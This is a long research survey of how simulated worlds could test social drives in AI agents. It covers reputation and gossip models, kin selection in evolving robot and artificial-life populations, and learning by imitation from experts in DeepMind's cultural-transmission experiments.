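Image scoring has a flaw, which Sigmund (2015) describes in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*. A player that refuses to help a defector loses score just like the defector did, so punishing defectors is costly. The remedy is to judge a refusal by who was refused. Three well-known rules work as follows:

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
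|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good player | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good player | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad player | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad player | bad | good | good |

If the rule can also depend on the donor's own reputation, there are 256 possible rules. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found that only eight of them, now known as the "leading eight", can sustain cooperation when everyone uses the same rule and agrees on each player's reputation. Under all eight, a player with a good reputation can refuse to help one with a bad reputation and keep its own.

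The audience's rule for judging behavior also determines what an approval drive teaches. A reader commenting on Byrnes's *Social drives 2* accepts that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms but doubts that it explains why they enforce them. If nobody yet punishes liars, it isn't obvious that punishing one would please anyone. A researcher could test this by raising agents with the drive in a world where at first nobody enforces norms.

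### When opinions differ

The leading eight work much less well when players form their own opinions. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is good and Charlie thinks he is bad. If Alice helps Bob, Charlie, who follows Stern Judging, concludes that Alice is bad too, so the disagreement about Bob leads to another about Alice. Sigmund calculates that if opinions are independent, players under Stern Judging end up thinking well of each other half the time. Under Simple Standing the share is 1 / (1 + √ε), where ε is the chance that an intended act of help fails, so with 1% errors it is 91%. Under image scoring, it is zero. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found that most of the leading eight fail to evolve under such conditions, and that the rest do not sustain full cooperation.

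In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) proved that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if players' opinions are independent. When Alice decides whether to help Bob, her future payoff depends on how Charlie will judge her, which depends on his own view of Bob. She can't infer his view from hers, so she does best either to help everyone or to help no one, depending on the costs and benefits. Once players stop discriminating, defectors have no incentive to cooperate.

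Gossip can bring opinions back into agreement. In one model that Murase and Hilbe analyse, players copy each other's opinions for a period τ. If a share *h* of all opinions are good, the chance that a second player thinks badly of somebody the first thinks well of is (1 – *h*)*e*^(–τ), compared with 1 – *h* without gossip. With *b* = 0.5, *c* = 0.3 and 2% errors of judgement, their formula predicts that Stern Judging is stable once τ exceeds about 0.40, so gossip has to remove about a third of these disagreements. If *b* is five times *c*, removing about a tenth is enough. The amount of gossip in a simulated world can therefore determine whether reputation has any effect, independently of the agents' drives.

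### COOPER: learning what a reputation means

In these models, the researcher writes the rule for judging others. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents learn it. In their method, COOPER, each agent gives every agent a score between –1 and 1, starting at 0, and nobody tells it that high scores are good. Each step has three parts:

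1. The agent reads the scores that its neighbours on a social network have given, and one neural network combines them with its own.
2. Chance pairs the agents. A second network chooses an action, using the agent's score for its partner and an estimate of its own reputation.
3. A third network revises the partner's score in the light of their last two encounters.

When the agents play among themselves, they are trained on the environment payoff plus a standard exploration bonus, with no separate reward for social behavior. Training adjusts the network that chooses actions and passes the corrections back to the two networks that score other agents, so an agent keeps a way of scoring others if it leads to actions with higher payoffs.

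The main test was a donation game in which helping gave the recipient *b* = 0.5 and took *c* = 0.3 from the helper. Ten COOPER agents, linked in a scale-free network where a few hubs have many neighbours, chose to help 72.6% of the time. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, received the same information but lacked the judging networks, and they converged on refusing to help even in a fully connected group with *c* = 0.1. In a grid world with the same temptation as Melting Pot's Coins, COOPER agents cooperated only moderately more than the baselines.

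Another baseline, LR2, multiplies each agent's reward by 0.5 + 0.5 × its reputation. An agent that helps and gets nothing back therefore loses more when its reputation is better: 0.15 points if its reputation is neutral and 0.3 if it is perfect. A designer of an approval drive would do better to add approval to the reward than to multiply the reward by it.

COOPER's results depended heavily on the conditions:

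| Condition | Share of helpful choices |
|---|---|
| Ten agents, truthful gossip, scores start at 0 | 0.726 |
| Scores start at –1 | 0.56 |
| Scores start at random values | 0.48 |
| Scores start at 1 | 0.38 |
| Agents can misreport their scores | 0.47 |
| 30 agents | 0.398 |
| 60 agents | 0.336 |

Song and colleagues suspect that cooperation falls in larger groups because gossip takes longer to reach everyone. The larger groups also had no more training steps than the small one. Cooperation declined without the gossip network and never emerged without the network that learns from encounters, presumably because the agents then had only rumours that were not based on observations.

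A COOPER agent showed the clearest sign of strategy when it joined nine agents with fixed rules. Two of the nine helped every agent, regardless of its reputation. The COOPER agent helped these two slightly less often than the others, but did not refuse them altogether, apparently because gossip would have reached agents that did care about reputation.

In a fully connected group, COOPER agents learned a stranger rule than any in the theory. Song and colleagues illustrate it with two players who can both give and receive in each round. An agent lowers its partner's score by about 1 after helping and raises it by about 1 after refusing. It helps partners who score above –0.3 and refuses those below –0.6. Two such agents start at 0 and help each other, earning 0.2 each. Both scores drop to –1, so they refuse each other in the next round, the scores return to 0, and the cycle repeats. They average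 0.1 per round, half of what steady help would earn.

Song and colleagues consider this arrangement stable because an agent that refuses once gains 0.3 and then loses 0.3 in the next round. But under their stated rule, an agent's choice depends only on its own last action. A partner that always refused would receive 0.5 every second round, an average of 0.25 per round. The two-player version of the rule therefore does not protect against a persistent defector.

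Connecting a drive to the learned scores also creates a problem. Under this rule, an approval drive that responded to a high score would reward an agent after its partner had refused to help it. This is another case of Byrnes's problem of unlabelled concepts, because the agents learned a number that influences how they treat each other but does not mean approval.

### Gossip Agents: a reward for being well thought of

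Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, took the opposite approach. They wrote the rules of judgement by hand and made reputation part of the reward. An agent that sees another behave well or badly records +1 or –1 and blends this into its running opinion. It then averages its opinions with those of every agent within a certain radius, which can be zero, a few squares or the whole world. Because the agents regroup or move around, the people they gossip with keep changing. Finally, the simulator averages the whole population's opinions of each agent over a recent period to get a reputation *E* between –1 and 1. The reward is

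*R* = environment payoff + β*E*,

with β = 1. The second term is a social drive, a simple relative of Approval Reward.

In the first of two games, 15 agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in random groups of five. Two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Agents trained without reputation consistently defected, while agents with reputation cooperated in about 95% of rounds.

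The drive alone may explain this, without any indirect reciprocity. Among cooperators, an agent with the best possible reputation earns 2 + β for cooperating, while a defector with the worst earns 3 – β. Cooperation is better whenever β is above 0.5, even if nobody treats defectors differently. The gossip radius hardly affected the level of cooperation. Wu and Silva suggest that the agents saw so much of each other that they hardly needed gossip. Another possible reason is that the radius controls only what the agents tell each other, while the reward counts everyone's opinion even when nobody talks.

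The other game, Harvest, puts ten agents in an apple field like the one in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest and gives them a beam that temporarily removes others from play. An agent loses reputation if an observer sees it eat one of the last two apples in view, and gains reputation if it stands beside such an apple without eating. Firing the beam at an agent in good standing also lowers the shooter's reputation, but firing at one in bad standing does not, which avoids image scoring's problem with justified punishment. Under one crude rule, an observer that sees no apples marks down every agent in view, regardless of who ate the apples, so an agent can protect its reputation by staying away from bare ground.

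Without reputation, the average harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent and then fell to about 50 as the agents learned to strip the field. With reputation, it exceeded 110 at every gossip radius. The harvest was largest when opinions reached the whole population, but it was shared less equally. Wu and Silva think this happened because everyone recognised the agents with bad reputations and kept firing at them, leaving them little chance to recover. Gossip within five squares kept most of the benefits without the loss of equality.

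These experiments cannot separate the effect of the drive from the strategic value of a good reputation, because the baseline removes both. Adding two groups would separate them. In the first, agents could see each other's reputations but would get no reward for their own. In the second, they would get the reward but could not see anyone's reputation. If only the second group cooperated, the drive would be responsible.

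### Gossip in words

Agents built on language models can gossip in sentences. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had such agents, each instructed to pursue its own interest, play a donation game in which no pair met twice. After each round, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

Eight models played with and without gossip. Without it, all four reasoning models refused to help every time, as game theory predicts for selfish players, while GPT-4o Mini, a chat model, helped 36% of the time. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100% across the eight models. But when the agents knew the number of rounds in advance, the reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip. A good reputation has no use after the last round, so a selfish player has no reason to help in that round. This removes the reason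 to help in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Zhu and colleagues added two players that always refused to help, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents compared the gossip with their own experience and so still earned more than the two liars. Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits.

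This study tests whether agents can work out that a good reputation benefits them, and the reasoning models evidently could. It also shows why the ability to build a reputation is poor evidence of a drive to build one. The same models, told throughout to pursue their own interest, cooperated 69% to 100% of the time when the rules made a good reputation worth having, and mostly refused to cooperate when the rules did not.

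### What the world must contain

Agents can build reputations only if others can recognise them from one meeting to the next. In the Melting Pot game described earlier, the players' colours change at every reset, so reputations don't carry over between episodes. A test of an approval drive needs lasting identities and a way for agents to take on new ones. If an agent behaves well under its established identity but badly under a new one, its good behaviour is probably meant to protect its reputation.

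It also requires witnesses with limited sight. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* points out that many models of indirect reciprocity assume everyone learns of every act. Walls, distance and darkness would let a researcher vary the chance *q* that others find out. A strategic agent should stop helping when *q* falls below roughly *c* / *b*, which is 0.6 in COOPER's main game. An agent with a strong approval drive might keep helping well below that point. Both kinds of agent must be able to tell who is watching, or they can't adjust their behaviour.

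Agents should be able to say false things. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites experiments in which people act on gossip even when it is unreliable, but both COOPER's main experiments and Gossip Agents assume honesty. Allowing lies also helps researchers test what kind of approval an agent wants. If agents can lie, one that only wants others to think well of it has no reason to carry out a rescue rather than falsely claim credit for one.

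Agents should be able to choose their partners, so that others can avoid an agent with a bad reputation as well as refuse to help it. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (2016) reports that gossip combined with partner choice lets cooperation spread even in large groups. Partner choice makes the simulated world more lifelike, but it also makes a good reputation more valuable to a selfish agent, so researchers should be able to switch partner choice off.

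### Acts that nobody will ever discover

With these mechanics in place, a researcher can remove the benefits of a good name and the audience separately. Suppose helping costs the agent something and brings it no other payoff. Four kinds of agent should then behave differently:

| Situation | Wants the benefits of a good name | Wants the approval of those present | Has learned to feel pride | Has Sympathy Reward |
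|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by others it will deal with again | helps | helps | helps | helps |
| Seen only by strangers who are leaving for good | refuses | helps | helps | helps |
| Nobody will ever know | refuses | refuses | helps | helps |
| Nobody will ever know, and following the norm benefits no one | breaks the norm | breaks the norm | follows the norm | has no reason to follow it |

The second row resembles the known last round in the study by Zhu and colleagues, where a good reputation is no longer useful but others can still see what the agent does. The last row is needed because pride and sympathy both predict help in private. The norm could be to leave the last apple in a patch that is about to disappear.

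An act is private only if the recipient, who is also a witness, cannot tell who helped. Even then, a strategic agent that has rarely been unobserved may help from habit. A twin without the drive should therefore grow up with the same private moments, and the test is informative only if this twin has learned not to help in private.

Gossip Agents would need few changes for such a test. Unseen actions, such as eating the last apple when nobody is watching, don't affect an agent's reputation. The simulator could record whether each last apple was eaten in view of another agent. If the agents ate these apples only when unseen, that would not be evidence against Approval Reward as Byrnes describes it. The reward in Gossip Agents comes from opinions that others actually hold, while the drive Byrnes describes responds to the agent's own thought of what someone would think. An agent that can't imagine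 an absent admirer has no way to develop pride, even if it is rewarded for approval.

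## Kin and inheritance in evolving populations

A tendency to help relatives can spread through a population even if nobody repays the helper, because a relative is likely to share any gene that made the helper help. Some simulated worlds model this process with agents that inherit traits from a parent and pass them on before they die. Social behaviour can then emerge without a researcher programming it, though it isn't always behaviour a designer would want.

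### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton published a condition under which natural selection favours a gene for helping:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both measured in fitness, which is roughly the expected number of offspring. The relatedness *r* measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the gene. If the gene's share is *p* in the whole population and *q* among those whom its carriers help, then

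*r* = (*q* – *p*) / (1 – *p*).

Suppose that *p*, the chance that two strangers' genes match, is 0.2. Full siblings inherit half of their genes from the same parental copy, and the other half match as often as strangers' genes do. Their chance of a match is therefore *q* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and their relatedness is *r* = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. For first cousins, *q* = 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.3 and *r* = 0.125. Relatedness is measured against the average because strangers also share most of their genes, and this does not make selection favour help between them.

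In the gate example from the start, agent A gives up one apple so that B can eat three. If every apple adds equally to fitness, selection favours opening the gate for a sibling (0.5 × 3 = 1.5) but not for a cousin (0.125 × 3 = 0.375). Selection would favour opening it for a cousin only if there were more than eight apples behind it. The biologist J.B.S. Haldane joked that he would die for two brothers or eight cousins (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020, *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*). At those numbers, the gain weighted by relatedness equals the loss.

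An agent with a social drive of strength *w* helps whenever *wb* > *c*. Selection favours helping whenever *rb* > *c*, so if *w* is heritable, selection should push it towards *r*, provided that costs and benefits are additive and the agent judges them correctly. The two quantities are still different, because *w* is part of an agent's reward function, while *r* describes the genetic relatedness between agents.

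Biologists disagree about how much Hamilton's rule explains. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that the rule's most general form covers all natural selection, including cases where *r* is positive without any kinship. Recent critics want to abandon inclusive fitness, the broader theory behind the rule, but Wild and West (2026) reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that the supposed problems rest on misunderstandings. In a simulation, researchers can set *r*, *b* and *c* themselves and see what evolves.

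### Robots that keep or share their food

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tests the rule with simulated versions of a small wheeled robot. Eight robots share an arena with eight food items, which they push to a white wall. Each robot's 33 genes set the 33 connection weights of its neural network. Two of the network's outputs drive the wheels. The third determines whether the robot keeps an item it delivers and earns *c* points, or shares it, in which case the other seven robots split *b* points.

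The researchers created relatives by cloning. In a group with three robots of one type, three of another and two of a third, 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14 of the 56 ordered pairs are clones, so relatedness is about 0.25. The five kinds of group were:

| Clones in the group of eight | Relatedness |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 3, 3 and 2 | 0.25 |
| 6, 1 and 1 | 0.54 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.75 |
| all eight | 1 |

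They combined these with five ratios of *c* to *b* and evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations under each combination. Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups. After ten one-minute trials, a robot's chance of passing on its genes was proportional to its points. The program then mutated the copied genes and started the next generation.

The robots began with random genes and at first shared about half of their items. Sharing became nearly universal wherever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and almost disappeared wherever *r* was smaller. Where *r* equalled *c*/*b*, the average stayed near one half while individual populations drifted far apart, as expected if selection favours neither behaviour.

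The match between Hamilton's rule and the results is impressive because his derivation assumes that genes have small effects, and over 40% of the medium-sized mutations that Waibel and colleagues tested changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. But the experiment's design also made a match more likely, because a shared item was worth the same however many other robots shared. In nature, the benefits of helping often depend on what others do.

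No robot earned points for its relatives' success. Sharing spread because, at high relatedness, most of the benefit went to copies of the sharer. The robots could not tell a clone from a stranger, so an outsider in a group with seven clones also received its share of the food. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes a related experiment in which unrelated robots evolved to push small items alone, while related ones pushed heavy items together to their own disadvantage.

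The designers still controlled selection by deciding how points determined the number of offspring. Lichocki, Floreano and Keller found that this choice affects whether cooperation evolves (*Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, 2013).

### Birth and death without a reset

In artificial-life worlds, more of that decision depends on how well agents survive and reproduce. These worlds run continuously, which removes the confound that resets created in the food-sharing worlds.

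In Avida, a widely used platform, each organism is a small program that copies itself one instruction at a time. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains that a mutation happens when a random instruction replaces the correct one during copying. *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms* describes an Avida world with 3,600 cells and at most one organism in each. Once the world is full, every newborn displaces the occupant of a random cell. Relatives soon scatter, which leaves little opportunity for kin selection.

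In other worlds, survival depends on energy. In Polyworld, every action uses energy, including neural network activity, and agents have to find food to survive. *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011) describes evolution there as having no fitness function once the population can sustain itself. But if the world is full when two agents mate, the program kills the agent with the lowest score on a measure that the designers wrote, so their judgement still influences which agents survive. Hahm (2022), in *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species*, proposes that parents use up materials to produce offspring, and that these materials return to the environment when an agent dies.

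If the program records each newborn's parent, researchers can trace a drive back through the lineage to where it first appeared. Without a reset, a whole population may die out. In one setting of a predator–prey simulation discussed below, the researchers could use only five of 13 runs. Results from surviving worlds may not be typical of all the worlds that started.

### Parents that feed their young

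*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) tests whether parental care would evolve in a simulated world. Up to 2,500 agents live on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. A newborn has 65 units of energy and loses 0.1 at each step if it stays idle, or 1.1 if it acts. Without food, an infant that acts at every step starves after about 60 steps, well before infancy ends at step 100. A plant provides 20 units. An agent with at least 85 units can use 30 to produce one offspring, which inherits its neural network with small random changes.

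An agent can also give a plant's worth of energy to a neighbour it is facing. It sees which agents are infants and which are its own offspring, but it gets no reward for feeding them. The agents learn nothing during their lives, so the behaviour can evolve only by mutation. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a Harvard project that also relies entirely on mutation and survival.

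Taylor-Davies and colleagues made life harder for infants by reducing the energy they got from food, or by making their attempts to eat or their attempts to move often fail. Feeding became more common and more selective where it seemed to benefit infants more. Selectivity measured how much more often agents fed their own offspring than they would have by feeding whoever was in front of them. The estimated benefit explained about a quarter of the variation in feeding and an eighth in selectivity, both on logarithmic scales.

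That estimate compares the lifespans of infants that were fed with those of infants that were not, but an infant that dies early has little time to be fed, so some difference would appear even if the food had no effect. Care also evolves more easily in this environment than in humans, because each infant is a near copy of a single parent. Relatedness is therefore close to 1, and selection favors feeding whenever *b* exceeds *c*. For a human parent, whose relatedness to a child is 0.5, *b* would have to exceed 2*c*.

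Researchers could use these parents to test social drives by giving them infants that do learn. The researchers wouldn't have to script the care, but the parents might respond poorly to infants that behave differently from their own.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) leaves much less to evolution. Its agents run on language models, and their young usually need parents to share food. Each offspring inherits its parent's moral type without mutation, so selection can change how common each type is but cannot create new types.

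### How agents find their relatives

Kin selection requires help to reach relatives more often than it would by chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues removed two possible ways for this to happen. In one set of runs, agents could no longer see which infants were their own. In another, newborns appeared at random locations instead of beside their parents. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of feeding and how much feeding evolved, but scattering the newborns weakened it more. If families stay together, an agent that feeds any nearby infant will often feed its own. If they are scattered, a parent that can recognise its infant still cannot feed it from across the map.

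Selection works against helping if neither proximity nor a recognition cue directs help to relatives. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes robots without memory that evolved with either clones or random partners. The robots with clones helped often. Those with random partners helped less often than robots that couldn't see their partners would have helped by accident, so they must have been avoiding helping.

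Genetic cues let agents target help more precisely, but the range of agents that count as kin also matters. *Suicidal selection* studies Avida organisms that can kill themselves to benefit their kin. If organisms with many genetic differences count as kin, cheats without the self-sacrifice gene benefit, but too narrow a definition excludes mutants that carry the gene. In another Avida experiment, organisms could sense genetic similarity directly. According to MSUToday's *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic*, populations that had been helping their relatives evolved to help genetically similar organisms instead.

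These differences affect how an agent is likely to treat a stranger. An agent that evolved with only physical closeness as a cue to kinship may help any newcomer that settles nearby, while one that evolved with a reliable cue does not have this tendency. Waibel and colleagues' robots, for example, fed the outsiders in their groups.

### Discovered, installed and learned

Agents may favour their relatives because they evolved a drive to do so, because a designer gave them one, or because they learned during their lives that it benefits them. Evolution can also produce the behaviour without a drive. The robots and the feeding parents had no reward function, only inherited responses.

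| Study | What offspring inherit | Source of the reward | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waibel and colleagues | behaviour | no reward | nobody |
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues | behaviour | no reward | nobody |
| Kanagawa and Doya | weights in the reward function | evolution | each agent, from scratch |
| Rosseau and colleagues | no offspring | designers | each agent |
| Abrantes and colleagues | genes that determine kinship | designers | agents that share networks |

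*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) is the clearest case of evolution producing a drive. Every agent inherits four numbers, which specify how rewarding it finds eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. Each newborn starts with a random neural network and learns its behaviour from these rewards. In the main experiment, five runs of 10.24 million steps each took the prey through about 500 generations.

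In most of these runs, prey evolved to enjoy the sight of other prey. In one run, the lineages split into a sociable group with little fear of predators and a fearful, solitary group, which eventually became the larger. Prey evolved to be more sociable when predators had bigger mouths and more solitary when food was scarce. When Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pits, agents consistently evolved to dislike the sight of each other.

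These drives reward an agent for how close others are, not for how they feel, so none of them is sympathy. Sympathy could not have evolved here because none of the four numbers encoded a response to another's need. A researcher could add a heritable sensitivity to a neighbour's hunger and test whether its strength settles near *r*.

*Habitats* (2026) allows a wider search. One language model examines the population and plans which agents to breed, and another writes the offspring's reward functions as code, so researchers can read the offspring's drives directly. But language models learn a great deal about human motives in training, and a human-like drive could come from that training instead of from selection.

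Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, installed a drive instead, developing an idea from an earlier workshop paper, *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula*. Every agent has a fixed list of genes, and *h* is the share of genes that two agents have in common. The reward for agent *i* after meeting agent *j* is

*r*ᵢ* = *P*ᵢ + *h* × *P*ⱼ,

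where the *P*s are their environment payoffs. This is a social drive with *w* = *h*. In one experiment, 64 agents, one for each combination of six two-variant genes, played the Prisoner's Dilemma with one another. They could recognise each opponent but not see its genes. They learned to cooperate with those for whom *h* was greater than *c*/*b*, and without the drive they all defected.

Rosseau and colleagues present this as a match with Hamilton's rule, but the match follows directly from the reward formula. Cooperating reduces an agent's reward by *c* and adds *hb* through the drive, so the experiment shows only that the agents learned to maximise their rewards. Also, *h* differs from Hamilton's *r* because it isn't measured against the population average. Two agents picked at random share half of their genes on average. With *h* = 0.5, they cooperate whenever *b* is more than twice *c*.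 Their relatedness in Hamilton's sense is zero, however, so a drive that evolved by kin selection would not lead them to help each other.

A second experiment replaced recognition with closeness. Agents used the same strategy with everybody and lived in eight communities of eight genetically identical agents. If links between communities are a tenth as likely as links within them, the network formula implies that 56% of an agent's partners are clones and that the average *h* across all its partners is about 0.75, so selection should favor cooperation when *b* is more than 1.3 times *c*. If links are equally likely everywhere, *b* has to be about twice *c*. Rosseau and colleagues did find more cooperation when communities were more closed.

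Learned favouritism can also arise without any social drive, such as when relatives live nearby and return favours. Researchers could swap newborns between families to tell the explanations apart. An agent with a drive that responds to genetic cues should favour relatives it has never met. An agent that favours its foster family may have learned that doing so benefits it, or it may have an innate drive that attaches to whoever is nearby in infancy, like the gosling's. Comparing it with a twin that lacks the drive and was raised in the same foster family would help to distinguish learning from an innate drive.

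### Nepotism and hostility to outsiders

A drive that evolves by kin selection is unlikely to extend to everyone. Suppose an agent gains *g* by taking something from another agent, which loses *d*. By Hamilton's reasoning, selection favours this when *g* > *rd*, where *r* is the relatedness between the two agents, so any gain is enough when *r* is zero.

Abrantes and colleagues rewarded each learning agent for every living copy of its genes, including copies that outlived it. An agent that killed another took half of its victim's food. The agents first learned to attack everybody, including relatives. Once they could recognise kin, they spared their families but kept attacking others, and average lifespan peaked. Later, old and infertile agents let younger relatives eat them. Rewarding agents for the number of their living relatives can favour killing one relative to feed others, because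 it does not reward the relatives' welfare.

Rosseau and colleagues expect hostility to depend on resources. If A shares 60% of its genes with both B and C, but B and C share only 20% with each other, scarcity might turn B and C into enemies while A has reasons to help both. A might mediate between them, or join one and destroy the other. Rosseau and colleagues have not yet run this experiment. Nautilus' *Is Tribalism a Natural Malfunction?* describes simple evolved machines that ended up in "a vicious tribalism".

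These results are a good reason not to deploy whatever evolution produces. They are a weaker objection to installing a drive, because a designer can set *w* without regard to kinship. Installing a drive is closer to what Byrnes proposes in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. He argues that the human circuits behind compassion are separable from those behind picking fights, so designers could strengthen compassion, perhaps beyond the human range, and remove the drive to pick fights. He expects side effects, and thinks that some other kind and unkind drives may be impossible to separate. Researchers could study such side effects in evolving populations by setting one inherited reward weight to zero in some newborns and seeing what else changes as they grow up.

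The rules of the simulated world also affect how agents treat each other. In the world of Abrantes and colleagues, eliminating the food reward for killing would remove one reason to attack strangers. Agents that evolve in close-knit groups without kin cues might come to help any neighbour. But if selection continues after a cue becomes available, that help may narrow again, as it did in Avida. Byrnes similarly worries that in a world with many AIs, competition could replace generous systems with selfish ones.

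A designer can also take control of selection. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage of AI copies that people keep or discard. In each generation, people reward either getting the task done or good conduct, and only the copies that acted on the rewarded objective multiply. A lineage whose copies all put the task first dies out the first time people reward conduct. If people reward the task with probability *p* and a share *f* of the copies put it first, long-run growth depends on

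*p* ln *f* + (1 – *p*) ln(1 – *f*),

which is highest when *f* = *p*. If people reward task results 80% of the time, selection favours a lineage that puts the task first 80% of the time. Human selection would therefore copy people's actual habits of reward, which may fall short of what they want from the system.

Whichever method a designer uses, a test for nepotism needs to include both kin and strangers, and to run when food is scarce and when it is plentiful. It should also give agents chances to gain by attacking others and record whether they do, because an agent that shares generously with its family may still rob everyone else.

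## Learning from experts in worlds that grow harder

Children also inherit skills and customs culturally, by learning them from people who already have them. A simulated childhood can offer this if some inhabitants of its world know things that the young agent does not. How much the agent learns from them depends partly on how hard its world is, because it learns little from tasks it has mastered or never completes. Some researchers therefore build worlds that become harder as the agent improves.

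### An expert who disappears

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained agents to learn a route from an expert, a scripted bot that knows the route and walks it. The agent moves around a bumpy field with obstacles and coloured spheres. It earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters and for each later one in the correct order, and loses 1 for a wrong one. The order is a cycle that works in both directions, and the agent is not told what it is. With *n* spheres, a random guess at the order is right with probability 2 / (*n* – 1)!, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. The program sometimes hides the expert, and the agent has to continue alone.

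To measure what passes from expert to agent, the researchers compare the agent's score when the expert stays throughout (*A*full), leaves halfway (*A*half) or never appears (*A*solo). With *E* as the expert's own score, cultural transmission is

*CT* = ½ (*A*full – *A*solo) / *E* + ½ (*A*half – *A*solo) / *E*.

An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores *E*, ½*E* and 0 in the three cases, so its *CT* is ½ + ¼ = 0.75. If it also remembers the route, its *CT* is 1. *CT* is 0 both for an agent that doesn't need the expert and for one that cannot do the task at all, so it is hard to interpret without the agent's score.

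In a small, empty field with four spheres, training went through four phases. The agent first learned to move about, then to follow the expert, and then to remember the route. Finally, its *CT* fell back towards 0 while its score kept rising, because it had learned to work out each new order by experiment. It became more efficient than the expert bot, which always walked through the centre of each sphere although touching the edge was enough. An agent that trained without an expert never scored at all, so here the agent had to learn by copying before it could work independently.

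### What copying requires

Bhoopchand and colleagues then removed the ingredients of their method in turn:

| Removed | Result |
|---|---|
| The expert | the agent avoided the spheres |
| Memory | no score |
| The attention signal | no score, as the agent treated the expert as background noise |
| The expert's disappearances | the agent followed but did not remember |
| The gradual rise in difficulty | much less transmission in complex worlds |

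The attention signal trains the agent's network to predict where the other player is. It isn't part of the reward, so it isn't a social drive, but Bhoopchand and colleagues compare it to the built-in human tendency to notice moving bodies. Without this signal, the agent learned nothing from the expert in front of it, and a test of a social drive could fail for the same reason.

The signal may also help with Byrnes's problem of unlabelled concepts. In the trained network, the researchers found a single neuron whose activity showed whether the expert was present. They could also detect the expert's presence from an agent's memory much more accurately if the agent had trained with the signal. A designer might be able to connect a drive to such a neuron, although its activity would show only whether somebody is there, not how they feel.

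Copying also requires that the expert know something the agent cannot see. The team's earlier preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), proves this for the simplest kind of learner, which stores a separate value for every situation. If such an agent sees everything that determines its reward, and the expert doesn't affect that reward, watching the expert gives it no new information. A child who could see everything in a simulated village would therefore have little reason to watch the adults.

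### A human expert, and a wrong one

In the tests with a human expert, the program replayed recordings of a team member walking the correct routes. The expert was present for only the first of ten consecutive trials of 900 steps each. The agent kept scoring well for several trials after the expert had gone, with both the human recordings and the bot, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps.

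In another test, the expert demonstrated one of the two correct directions. In 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed went in the demonstrated direction. But when the expert walked a wrong route, the agent copied that too, and kept following it after the expert left. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of experts, including careless ones and ones with different goals, so that agents learn whom to copy.

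The human routes all came from recordings of one person, and a recording cannot react to the agent. The researchers also could not tell whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or only a path across the field. They propose moving the spheres when the expert leaves.

The agent followed, watched and imitated another player purely for its own points, so none of this is evidence of a social drive. Such imitation is a confound for Approval Reward, because Byrnes thinks people imitate those they admire partly from a drive to feel liked by them. A researcher could separate the two explanations by letting the agent practise both directions until it is equally good at them, before showing it a companion who prefers one. The demonstration would then contain no useful information, so a twin without the drive would have no reason to switch to the companion's direction.

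Bhoopchand and colleagues compare the expert's increasing absences to the development of secure attachment. The comparison applies only to the agent's growing independence, because the bot offers no comfort and the agent never needs any.

### Adjusting the difficulty automatically

A complex world was too hard for an untrained agent, even with an expert. The researchers used automatic domain randomisation, which draws each setting of the world, such as its size or the density of obstacles, from a range that changes during training. The program widened the ranges when transmission rose above 0.85 and narrowed them when it fell below 0.75. After about 100 hours, the agent had learned to follow the expert in small, simple worlds, and the ranges began to grow. Agents trained in the hardest worlds from the start, or on a fixed mixture of easy and hard ones, did significantly worse.

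Bhoopchand and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the gap between what a child can do alone and what it can do with help. The program adjusts the world to keep the agent in that zone, much as the scripted peer in the SocialAI School does by fetching some of the apples itself. But *CT* falls both when an agent struggles and when it no longer needs its expert, and the program would make the world easier in both cases.

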